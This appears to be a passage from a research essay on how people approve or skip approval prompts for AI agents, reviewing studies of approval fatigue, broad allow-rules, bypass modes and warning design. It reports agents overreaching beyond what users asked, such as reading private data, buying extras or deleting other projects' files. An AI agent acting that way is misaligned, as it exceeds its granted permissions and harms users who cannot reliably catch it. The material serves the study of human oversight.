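Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Of all the developers, 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did too. This matters because an agent can delete data or read a password while producing good code. In the household, the owner might study her bank statement every month but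 still approve the Sunday list unread, and so learn about a payment only after it had gone out.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. Heavy users probably hear about more problems and also approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approval may also have caused some of the problems that developers knew about. The survey offers little evidence that warning an owner about bad decisions would make her read her check-ins.

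Refusing a request can also seem pointless. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and kept working. Codex may have found a legitimate alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had stayed within the limits those refusals were meant to set. Like the website visitors who thought "Decline" would change nothing, a person in that position has less reason to read the next request.

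### A simulated day with an overreaching assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people who are more like the household owner. The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in the software industry. They spent about 11 minutes supervising an imaginary assistant through one day as it handled their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. The assistant took 18 scripted actions. Eleven were necessary for the job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the person had asked for.

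Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action
- 44 people decided only about ten actions that a model had picked out, which included all seven cases of overreach
- 35 people first wrote standing rules, which are decisions made in advance to allow, refuse or ask about a whole class of actions

Every prompt described the action in plain language, such as "Read your recent bank transactions". People who decided about every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those who decided only about actions the model selected blocked 53.9%, and those with standing rules blocked 39.6%. In the first two groups, 94.1% and 96.9% of the necessary actions went ahead, so these people weren't simply refusing everything.

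People's answers depended heavily on what the assistant wanted to do. The table shows the share of people who approved each case of overreach when prompted.

| Overreach | Decided about every action | Decided about the model's selection | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
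| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

These figures are hard to treat as catch rates because people sometimes welcome overreach. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport, but many people would be glad that it did. A person who reads a prompt, likes the idea and approves it has used the prompt as intended. Excluding the airport call, people who decided about every action blocked 68% of the overreach.

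Some approvals are harder to defend because they contradicted participants' earlier answers. Before the simulated day began, participants said whether an assistant should do various things automatically, ask first or never do them. In the group with standing rules, 56 prompts later concerned something the person had said an assistant should never do, and people approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, since $12 of insurance is easier to accept than an unspecified extra. They may also have forgotten what the job was. The earlier questions made clear that the person hadn't asked for the action, but the prompts described only the action, so people had to compare each prompt with the day's instructions themselves to notice the overreach.

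### Standing rules that mostly said "ask"

Standing rules should help with repeated prompts because a person can think once, when no action is waiting, and then apply the rule to later cases. Each person in Yan's third group wrote four rules, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each rule, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

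The 35 people in this group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Sixteen of them chose "ask" for all four of their rules. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 cases of overreach went back to the person as prompts, while the rules blocked 31 and let 15 through. People approved 133 of the 199 (66.8%), compared with 40.3% among people who decided about every action.

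Choosing "ask" was understandable, since a "never" rule can also block something useful. The group's few "never" rules stopped 11 actions that the job required. But both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule there would have stopped them without blocking anything the job required. For that category, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known that both actions would be overreach when they wrote the rule, and "ask" probably looked like the cautious choice, but it made their protection depend on how well they would answer a prompt later.

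The reason this group approved so much more is less clear. People who chose "never" for a category didn't see prompts in it, so the prompts went to people with more permissive views. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group blocked less overreach even counting everything its "never" rules stopped. People who have just written rules may also feel they have already dealt with the risk, and may treat a prompt as a sign that the system is working. They didn't rush, spending about nine seconds on each prompt compared with eight in the group that decided about everything, although they also skipped some of the easiest decisions. Yan doesn't claim to know the cause, and the experiment compared whole systems instead of changing one feature at a time.

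The groups also weren't fully randomized. Yan first assigned participants at random to all three, then recruited more people only for the group with standing rules, which had ended up smaller. The later recruits could have differed from the earlier ones, but they didn't create the gap between standing rules and deciding about every action. That gap was 25 percentage points among the 94 randomly assigned participants, compared with 20 in the full sample, though only 16 of the 94 had standing rules. The smaller gap between standing rules and the model's selection is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

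People with standing rules rated their control, effort and understanding about the same as the other groups did, even though they let through, on average, about one and a half more cases of overreach than people who decided about every action. An owner's feeling of control over her household is therefore a poor test of whether her check-ins work, as the group-chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues also suggested.

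### Why one group caught so much more

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the bad actions, while people in Yan's study who decided on every action caught 59.6%. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the next step, caught 45% of the unsafe actions, which falls between the other two results.

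| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants who decided about every action | Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with a conventional prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,053 | 34 | 20 |
| Prompts per person | More than 50 in some sessions | 18 | 12 |
| Bad actions among them | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| What the prompt showed | A command | The action in plain language | A short description |
| Main task | Coding | Supervising an assistant | Reviewing an agent's actions |
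| Catch rate | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45.0% |

The **number of prompts** can explain only a little of the 46-point gap between the first two. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session, so removing the effect of long sessions would narrow the gap by three or four points. Prompts that people had seen before the study might matter more. Anyone who works with coding agents has probably approved thousands, while most of Yan's participants had probably approved very few. Neither study reports how many prompts its participants had approved before.

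The rarity of bad actions probably played a larger part. People who see seven bad actions among 18 soon learn to expect them, but Anthropic's testers saw only one. In the visual-search experiment described earlier, making the target rare raised misses from 7% to 30%. An equally large effect here would account for about half of the gap. But the share of bad actions didn't make much difference within Yan's study. People who saw only the prompts the model selected, 70% of which were overreach, blocked slightly less of the overreach than people who decided about everything.

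Plain language helps when people can't work out what a command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a short command that runs a setup script. It looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Anthropic described its commands as clearly dangerous, but how clear the danger is depends on the reader. The company's text calls the participants professional testers, while its chart caption, as Willison reproduces it, calls them developers. A tester who seldom uses a command line might not recognize a destructive command.

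Hossain and colleagues directly tested the effect of giving people more information. People who also saw the exact details of the action caught 56.7% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the details, the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps caught 67.5%. This last group took a median of 39 seconds per decision instead of 16, and approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a better-informed person evidently can catch unsafe requests that an attentive person with a vague prompt would miss.

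The **kind of action** could have raised either group's catch rate. Most people have views about strangers learning that they are away from home, or an assistant reading their private messages, and need no expertise to object. They may not care much what happens to files on a test machine. But a clearly dangerous command should be easier to refuse than a $12 insurance policy that some travellers would want. If people had read both kinds of request with equal care, the kind of action alone might have given Anthropic's testers the higher catch rate.

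Priming may have raised Yan's figures considerably. Before the task, every participant answered eight questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. The questions covered buying an optional extra, posting a public update, deleting an old record, looking through financial accounts and reading private messages, all without the person having asked for it. They closely matched six of the seven cases of overreach in the task. The seventh was the airport call, which 88% of people approved when they decided about every action. The other 12% caught it, a rate close to that of Anthropic's testers. The call was also the most helpful of the seven actions, so this doesn't prove that priming made the difference. Still, it is a reason not to expect a 60% catch rate from people who haven't just thought about the risks.

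The people in the three studies also had different tasks. Yan told participants, "Your job is to make decisions as it acts, like supervising a new assistant." Answering prompts was their whole task, as it was for Hossain and colleagues' volunteers. Anthropic's testers had coding work to do, and each prompt delayed it. This difference and the priming seem the most likely explanations for much of the gap, but nobody has varied them while keeping everything else the same.

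The household owner has something in common with both groups. Her Sunday list describes familiar matters in plain language, and she can read it when she isn't busy with another task. But mistakes on it are rare, and no questionnaire has just reminded her what to look for, so neither 14% nor 60% is a good estimate of her catch rate.

### What happens over months

Yan's simulated day took 11 minutes, and Anthropic's testers each took part in one session, so neither study can show whether people recover between sessions or start each one a little less attentive than the last. In the five-day experiment with security warnings, people recovered about half of each day's lost attention overnight. If the same were true of people approving an agent's actions, a tester who caught 5% of dangerous commands at the end of Monday would do better on Tuesday morning, but not as well as on Monday morning.

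It is unclear how this would apply to a weekly check-in, because the number of prompts depends on what counts as one. The owner will need almost a year to see 50 if each Sunday message is one prompt, but she will pass 50 in the third week if each of the 20 items on her list counts separately.

Single sessions also leave out the consequences of a bad approval. Over several months, a developer might lose a day's work to a command they approved without reading, and be more careful afterwards. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Months without trouble could make people less careful. Neither experiment let people learn from experience, since the dangerous command did nothing and the simulated assistant spent no real money.

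Some field evidence covers a longer period, though it concerns reviews of finished code rather than permission for single actions. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source software. The data cover 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes outright in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Explicit requests for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

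In the same software projects, approvals of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The agents' changes also didn't get smaller, so the reviews hadn't become easier in that respect.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the results best, mainly because the reviewers commented less as they approved more. They argue that people who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. This argument is weak because a reviewer has less to say about code that needs no changes, so better code would produce both more approvals and fewer comments. People with good reason to trust an agent might also sensibly inspect its work less. Developers updated the agents during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the code's quality directly. The median time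 before a review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that could reflect a longer queue and doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

Even at the end of the period, these reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes outright, compared with 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. They were working on real projects, could see the finished change and had chosen to review it. People can evidently review machine-made work for months without starting to approve it automatically, though nobody knows how many faults these reviewers missed.

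To measure a decline in the catch rate, researchers would have to plant errors in people's own work or affairs repeatedly over several months. They would also have to keep participants who no longer wanted prompts. New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and do so more often as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. If the people who find prompts least useful switch them off first, the catch rate among the remaining users could hold steady or rise while fewer people check anything.

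## How people switch approval prompts off

An opt-out check-in can also fail if the owner turns it off to get rid of one badly timed message and then misses a year of questions she would have wanted to answer. But turning it off isn't always a failure. If she has decided that she doesn't care which company supplies her electricity, the assistant should stop asking.

Switching prompts off at least leaves an accurate record of how little an owner supervises her assistant. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when people's approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest. An owner who approves everything unread therefore appears to be supervising when she isn't. She may not lose much protection by switching the prompts off either. If she was catching only 14% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, those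 are the only additional ones she will miss.

### Three ways out

People who use coding agents can stop the prompts by clicking "always allow", writing a broad standing rule, or choosing a mode that skips approval. Before running a project's tests, Claude Code can offer three versions of "yes", according to Anthropic's documentation. The user can approve the command once, approve it and turn off prompts for similar commands, or approve it and hand later decisions to the automated reviewer. The last two options remove later prompts and take no more effort than approving once.

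How long approval prompts stay off depends on what the agent wanted to do. They stay off longest for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can run any program on the computer.

| Choice in Claude Code | What the agent stops asking about | How long the choice lasts |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't ask again" for a file edit | Further file edits | Until the session ends |
| "Don't ask again" for a shell command | The commands named in the prompt | Permanently, in that project |
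| Allow-rule written by hand | Any command that fits the rule | Until someone removes it |
| Bypass mode | Nearly everything | One session, or every session if it is the default |

Agents often join several shell commands into one, and a single click to approve the combined command can save up to five permanent rules. Some rules also allow far more than they seem to. For example, an agent with permission to run any Python program can write one that deletes a folder and then run it. Bypass mode is broader still, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only in environments isolated from the rest of the computer.

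*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a single "Always Allow" can let through. In 50 real agent sessions containing 1,435 actions, the researchers identified 291 actions that went beyond what the user's earlier approvals had covered. In one session, an agent working in one project's folder later deleted a folder belonging to another project. When the researchers replayed the sessions with "Always Allow" switched on for each tool, all 291 actions went ahead without a prompt.

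That result follows from how the permission works, because once it is granted the assistant never asks about the same tool again. Some of the 291 actions may also have been harmless and welcome. The more informative figure is the share of actions that went beyond the original approval, which was about a fifth. An owner who clicks "always allow" on a payment to her plumber may be thinking about that plumber, while the assistant treats her click as permission for payments in general.

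Prompts can also disappear without anyone choosing to turn them off. In a test of the system described in *Hedwig*, a simulated user approved 95% of requests. The system inferred that this user preferred fewer check-ins and stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans, though it still asked about security-sensitive files. A careful user with a good assistant might approve 99% of its requests, so this kind of inference could remove check-ins for people who do read them.

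### How often people use them

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, according to Anthropic, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. None of these choices replaces the person with another reviewer.

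The 62% is the least alarming of these figures because it includes anyone who has exempted even one harmless test command. The 25% counts sessions, not people, so heavy users weigh more heavily in it.

The allow-rules are more worrying because most of them seem to be very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow whole programming languages, which it considers essentially the same. If these are shares of all users, as their total of 48% suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule switched off almost all protection for shell commands. If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about a quarter of all users switched off that protection.

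Yan's participants, by contrast, mostly chose "ask" when they wrote standing rules. They wrote their rules before seeing any prompts, whereas many developers probably write theirs after seeing hundreds. The comparison is loose because Anthropic counted only rules that allow commands, but it suggests that people write more permissive rules once prompts start to annoy them.

Li and colleagues found some direct evidence of this motive. Before their experiment, they asked 16 people how often they selected "Always Allow" just to stop a prompt from appearing. Thirteen reported doing so, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The possible answers were "never", "sometimes", "often" and "always", so the thirteen may include people who do it only occasionally.

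The same people were more restrained during the experiment. With an ordinary prompt that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow", they chose "Always Allow" for 13.3% of decisions. But even this rate adds up quickly, because each choice outlasts the prompt. If a person chose it at random 13.3% of the time, the chance of doing so at least once in five prompts would be

1 − 0.867⁵ ≈ 51%

Participants also hadn't fully understood what the "Always Allow" button did. The researchers described four situations in which clicking it led to something unintended. Most participants hadn't expected these outcomes, and the median concern rating was the highest possible.

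Some people have suffered damage after switching protection off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 public reports about agents and files and identified problems with user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its protection against deletion so it could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

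These reports don't establish that automatic approval makes damage more likely. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that began in bypass mode. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the reports cover 13 agents and people may not have mentioned which mode they were using. Also, 83 of the total described a weakness that hadn't yet led to demonstrated harm. But the similarity isn't surprising if people catch few dangerous actions when asked, because removing the prompts would then cause little additional damage.

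### Approving less and interrupting more

People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

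Anthropic thinks people are moving from approving actions to monitoring them. New users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is reasonable, because people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more often.

However, interruptions could rise even if people became less attentive. A user who is asked to approve each action can object at the prompt, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Suppose each turn brings three prompts and she refuses 3% of them, the rate Anthropic reported in August 2026. She would refuse something in about 9% of turns, in addition to interrupting in 5%. An experienced user who saw no prompts and interrupted in 9% of turns would object less often overall.

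The people who keep using an agent may also differ from those who give up. Anthropic published the study's figures on experience on 18 February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. If a fifth of new users always approved everything automatically and the rest never did, the share of sessions with automatic approval would start at 20%. It would double to 40% by 750 sessions, without anyone changing their behaviour, if the first group were 2.7 times as likely to get that far.

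Anthropic acknowledges two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Some of the change may also reflect the product's settings, because Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time and new users started out approving actions whether or not they preferred to work that way.

The most important missing information is what problems the interruptions caught. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14%, the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. The published list is incomplete and has no category for stopping a harmful action, though some of the corrections may have done that.

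Without this information, the interruption rate has the same weakness as the approval rate. Interrupting 9% of turns could be excellent if 10% go wrong, but poor if 30% do. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as a good sign too. It may be right in both cases, but then a rise or fall in interventions doesn't by itself show whether people are paying attention.

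### What people notice when they watch

Independent data suggest that developers keep looking at an agent's results. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of turns, they pushed back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote more than 99% of the final code as when they wrote some or all of it themselves.

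But developers who delegated nearly all the writing introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, and these early adopters may not be typical. Still, a developer who judges an agent's work by using the program may never notice a security hole, which is much less obvious in use than a broken button.

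The damage may also be done before someone watching can react. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the time they noticed was known. But they had losses they couldn't undo in 40% of the cases where it was known whether they recovered their data. Public reports probably overstate how quickly people notice, because people who never notice the damage don't report it.

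Developers still make most of the decisions about what they want done, which is a stronger argument that switching off prompts isn't neglect. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to identify who made each meaningful decision. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A developer who turns off prompts for individual commands may therefore still control the choices that matter most to her.

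The Sunday list mixes these two kinds of decision. Choosing which day to pay the water bill concerns how to run the household, while trimming the cousin's gift partly concerns what the household is for. If the owner turns off the whole list because she is tired of the first kind, she also stops being asked about the second.

The owner would also find it harder to switch to monitoring. A typical Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a developer can easily watch the work and test the result. The owner isn't there when her assistant moves the money, and her bank statement would show the smaller gift but not the reason for it. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in fields such as finance.

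### How one impatient moment can last for years

An owner who usually wants check-ins may still spend most of her time without them, because each one is a chance to turn them off and nothing reminds her to turn them back on afterward.

Let *q* be the chance that she turns the check-ins off in a week when they are on, and *r* the chance that she turns them back on in a week when they are off. If these chances stay the same, then in the long run

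share of weeks with check-ins = *r* ÷ (*q* + *r*)

Suppose a user with check-ins on has a 2% chance of turning them off in any given week (*q*). The chance that she turns them off at least once in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%. If her weekly chance of turning them back on (*r*) is 0.1%, she will have check-ins in about 5% of weeks in the long run. This resembles a website that keeps asking for consent until a visitor says yes, except that here the answer that lasts is the one that turns the prompts off.

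The percentages are invented, but some products do keep a momentary choice in effect. According to *Permission modes*, from the data company Snowflake, turning on bypass mode in one chat with its coding agent affects every project on that computer and all future chats until the user changes it back.

Claude Code's automated reviewer ignores the broadest allow-rules while it is on but leaves them in the settings file, so they take effect again if the user switches back to manual approval. A developer who switches back because a job is delicate may therefore not get the prompts she expects.

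Permissions can instead expire, as they already do for file edits in Claude Code. Suppose the owner's opt-out expired after three months. With the same 2% chance of turning the check-ins off each week, she would have them for an average of 50 weeks and then go without them for 13. She would get them nearly 80% of the time instead of 5%. The disadvantage is that an owner who had carefully decided to stop them would have to turn them off again every three months.

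## Designs that make a prompt harder to skip

If the owner of the Sunday list leaves it switched on, a designer can try to make her look at it before she answers. The methods range from coloured lettering to forms that stay on screen until she has done some work. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people couldn't turn the prompts off. The owner can, so a design that irritates her may lead her to turn off the check-ins altogether.

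### Highlighting the important text

The least demanding method is to make the decisive words stand out. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested several ways of doing this. The researchers paid people to review three game websites and secretly ran one of the sites themselves. That site showed 2,277 people an imitation Windows prompt to install software. The publisher was given as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", spelled with zeros, for others.

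With a plain message, 63% of people installed the software when the publisher's name was genuine and 61% did when it was fake. When the name was highlighted in yellow lettering on a black background, the figures were 65% and 39%. Highlighting therefore seemed to prevent many installs from the fake publisher without requiring users to do anything extra.

Highlighting stopped working once people were used to it. In another experiment, the researchers asked people to dismiss as many pop-ups as they could in five minutes. At first, each pop-up had a status line that counted the ones already dismissed, and only "yes" worked as an answer. Halfway through, the line changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish the study early. Only 14% of people with the plain pop-up did so the first time the instruction appeared, compared with 15% of people with the highlighted one. By then, people in both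 groups had typically dismissed at least 50 pop-ups.

Users get used to a highlight that appears every time. Polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance, partly avoid this problem. A highlight reserved for unusual items might too, but this experiment tested neither design.

The order of the text may also matter. Bravo-Lillo (2014), in *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, showed 1,264 people installation messages that advised them to install only if they trusted the publisher. Among people who saw a fake publisher name, moving this advice from the beginning to the end seemed to make a correct response less likely, though the effect barely reached statistical significance. Putting the decisive sentence first takes no extra work, so it is worth doing even on weak evidence.

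### Moving the buttons

If the "approve" button is never in the same place twice, the owner can't press it by reflex. There is some evidence that disrupting a habit this way slows people down. Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits*, found that people got faster as they formed a habit around an interface, and lost the whole gain when the habit was disrupted. But a slower answer isn't necessarily a more careful one, because an owner who has to hunt for the button may still not read the list.

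A larger version of the pop-up experiment gives better evidence of how much moving a prompt helps people pay attention to it. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues placed each pop-up at a random position on the page and varied how many pop-ups people dismissed before the status line changed. According to Bravo-Lillo's dissertation, 47% of people with the plain design obeyed the new instruction at once if they had dismissed only one pop-up before it. The share was 21% after 20 pop-ups and 7% after about 190.

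The pop-ups moved around in every group, so the experiment can't show whether the movement helped a little, but the movement clearly didn't prevent a steep decline. The buttons stayed in the same places within the box. Swapping "yes" and "no" would disrupt the habit more, but it would also make people press the wrong one by accident, and the assistant couldn't tell those mistakes from real decisions.

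### Making the safe choice prominent

A designer can also change which answer is easiest to give. Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, and it explains most of the success of their redesigned Chrome warning. The new warning had a bright blue button for leaving the site and hid the link for continuing, in plain grey text, until the user clicked "Advanced".

To separate the effect of the layout from that of the wording, they ran four versions in a field experiment in 2014.

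| Version of the warning | Share of warnings after which users stayed away |
|---|---|
| Old text, old layout | 30.9% |
| New text, old layout | 32.1% |
| New text, new layout, grey background | 58.3% |
| New text, new layout, yellow background | 53.3% |

Rewriting the text in simpler language achieved almost nothing by itself. The layout added 26 percentage points.

The benefit also lasted. When Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% about four months later. But most users saw at most one such warning a month, so few had seen the new design often enough to tire of it. That frequency is still more realistic for a weekly or monthly check-in than 190 pop-ups in a few minutes.

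People still didn't understand the danger much better. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email might get malware on their computer or have the email read by a hacker. The second answer was correct, and random guessing would have picked it 50% of the time. With the new text, 49% chose it, compared with 38% for the old Chrome text.

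Felt and colleagues wanted to inform people and treated steering them as second best. Steering is easy to defend here because a user who leaves a harmless website usually loses little. But someone who doesn't notice the "Advanced" link may think the site is unreachable, or switch to a less protective browser. The researchers found no complaints about a missing link in Chrome's help forum, but they couldn't measure how many people gave up without complaining. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) describes a similar redesign for Firefox, which aimed to help users understand the warning, choose safely, and stay with the browser. Mozilla reports that it met these goals.

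### Delays, swipes and retyping

More demanding designs disable the "yes" button for a few seconds or until the user has done something with the text. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested four of these:

- a delay of about five seconds while a highlight moved toward the status line
- a gradual reveal, in which the status line faded in letter by letter
- a swipe, in which the user moved the mouse across the line
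- retyping, in which the user copied the line out, with pasting disabled

The table shows how many people obeyed the changed instruction the first time they saw it. The fourth column covers people who dismissed pop-ups for two and a half minutes, with the typical number they dismissed in brackets. The last column shows how long people typically spent on the twentieth pop-up.

| Design | After 1 pop-up | After 20 pop-ups | After 150 seconds of pop-ups | Time for the 20th |
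|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47% | 21% | 7% (192) | 1.2 s |
| Highlighted | 51% | 14% | 12% (198) | 1.0 s |
| Delay | 83% | 60% | 44% (50) | 6.8 s |
| Gradual reveal | 77% | 55% | 56% (48) | 7.0 s |
| Swipe | 58% | 55% | 59% (77) | 3.9 s |
| Retyping | 71% | 87% | 87% (24) | 12.9 s |

Only swiping and retyping, which made people handle the text itself, showed no decline. A delay is weaker because people can look elsewhere until it ends, though after 20 pop-ups it was still doing about as well as the swipe. The swipe looked steady partly because it began at a lower level. People took a median of 39 seconds to complete the first swipe, and many may have been too busy working out what to do to notice what the line said.

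Oddly, retyping worked better with repetition. Bravo-Lillo suggests that people became more eager to escape as the task grew more tedious, and that the new instruction offered them a way out. If so, the 87% partly reflects annoyance. An owner annoyed by check-ins could turn them off instead.

The swipe's resistance to habituation also did not fully replicate. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, reran the plain and swipe versions with the original software. The share of people who obeyed the new instruction fell from 55% after one pop-up to 37% after 20 with the swipe, and from 28% to 15% with the plain version. After 20 pop-ups, the share was still more than twice as high with the swipe.

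Busse and colleagues then ran a more realistic version with 1,236 people. Participants had to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown". Some earned a small bonus for each correct acceptance and lost all of it if they accepted an unknown message. Putting money at stake cut the share of wrong answers by 12 to 14 percentage points. With the plain design, the share of wrong answers was 16 points higher among people who had first answered 20 dialogs than among those who had answered one. Swiping removed nearly all of that increase. However, the group with 20 dialogs also saw bad messages less often during the test itself, so rarity may have caused some of the difference.

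The effect of money supports the earlier calculation about when reading is worth the effort, since people read more carefully when they stand to lose something by making a mistake. Requiring a swipe can't give the owner that reason to read, but it can stop her from approving an item before she has glanced at it.

### What the extra seconds buy

Retyping a line for each of 20 items would take the owner about three and a half hours over fifty weeks, at the speed people reached in the experiment. Swiping would take about 65 minutes and the plain design 20. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how many more mistakes she would catch:

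extra time per extra catch = extra seconds per item ÷ (*b* × gain in catch rate)

Suppose 1% of items are wrong (*b* = 0.01) and her catch rates match the figures after 20 pop-ups in the 2014 experiment. Swiping takes 2.7 seconds longer than the plain design and raises the catch rate by 34 points, so she spends about 13 extra minutes for each additional mistake she catches. Retyping takes about 30 extra minutes per additional catch compared with the plain design. Switching from swiping to retyping takes about 47 extra minutes for each further mistake caught.

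On these figures, retyping would make sense for a lapsed insurance policy but not for a magazine subscription. The estimate also overstates how well both designs would work, because the people in the experiment only had to notice an instruction, while the owner has to notice that the gift to her cousin has shrunk and then decide whether she minds.

In the installation experiment, some people noticed that the software's name was misspelled and installed it anyway. Of 96 people who had to retype the name "Miicr0s0ft", 31 installed the software, and 23 of those could later pick the misspelled name from a list. In pilot tests, people who installed it despite noticing the misspelling often said that their antivirus software would protect them. Making a prompt harder to skip doesn't correct a mistaken belief about what happens after someone approves it.

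Obstacles can also discourage people from approving things they want. In a separate experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had an online game request either a harmless website cookie or access to every file on the computer.

| Design | Allowed the cookie | Allowed access to all files |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57% | 51% |
| Five-second delay | 36% | 27% |
| Ten-second delay | 24% | 19% |
| Retyping | 23% | 7% |

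The groups with delays or retyping had only 28 to 37 people each, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, doubling the delay seems to have put people off harmless requests about as much as dangerous ones. The longer delay may just have made people give up, although the right-hand column alone makes them look more careful.

### Required reasons and hard stops

Asking the owner to type a reason for her approval is harder to enforce than asking her to copy a line. Software can check a copied line against the original, but it can't easily check whether a reason is sincere. Giving a sincere reason may take more thought than copying, but an owner in a hurry can enter "fine" or a full stop. A language model could reject those, but she would soon learn which short phrases it accepts.

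A reason might be harder to fake if another person read it. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón tried this in 2007 by combining customized warnings with a notice that others could read users' answers to security dialogs. According to Busse and colleagues, these dialogs resisted habituation in the laboratory, but the auditing takes too much work for most everyday software. In a household, the owner's partner could read her reasons, though the partner would have to be willing to do the careful reading that the owner has stopped doing.

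Requiring a response isn't enough, judging by a 2010 hospital trial by Strom and colleagues. They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with common painkillers, a combination that can cause bleeding. The standard alert needed no answer, while the other required one. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the standard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

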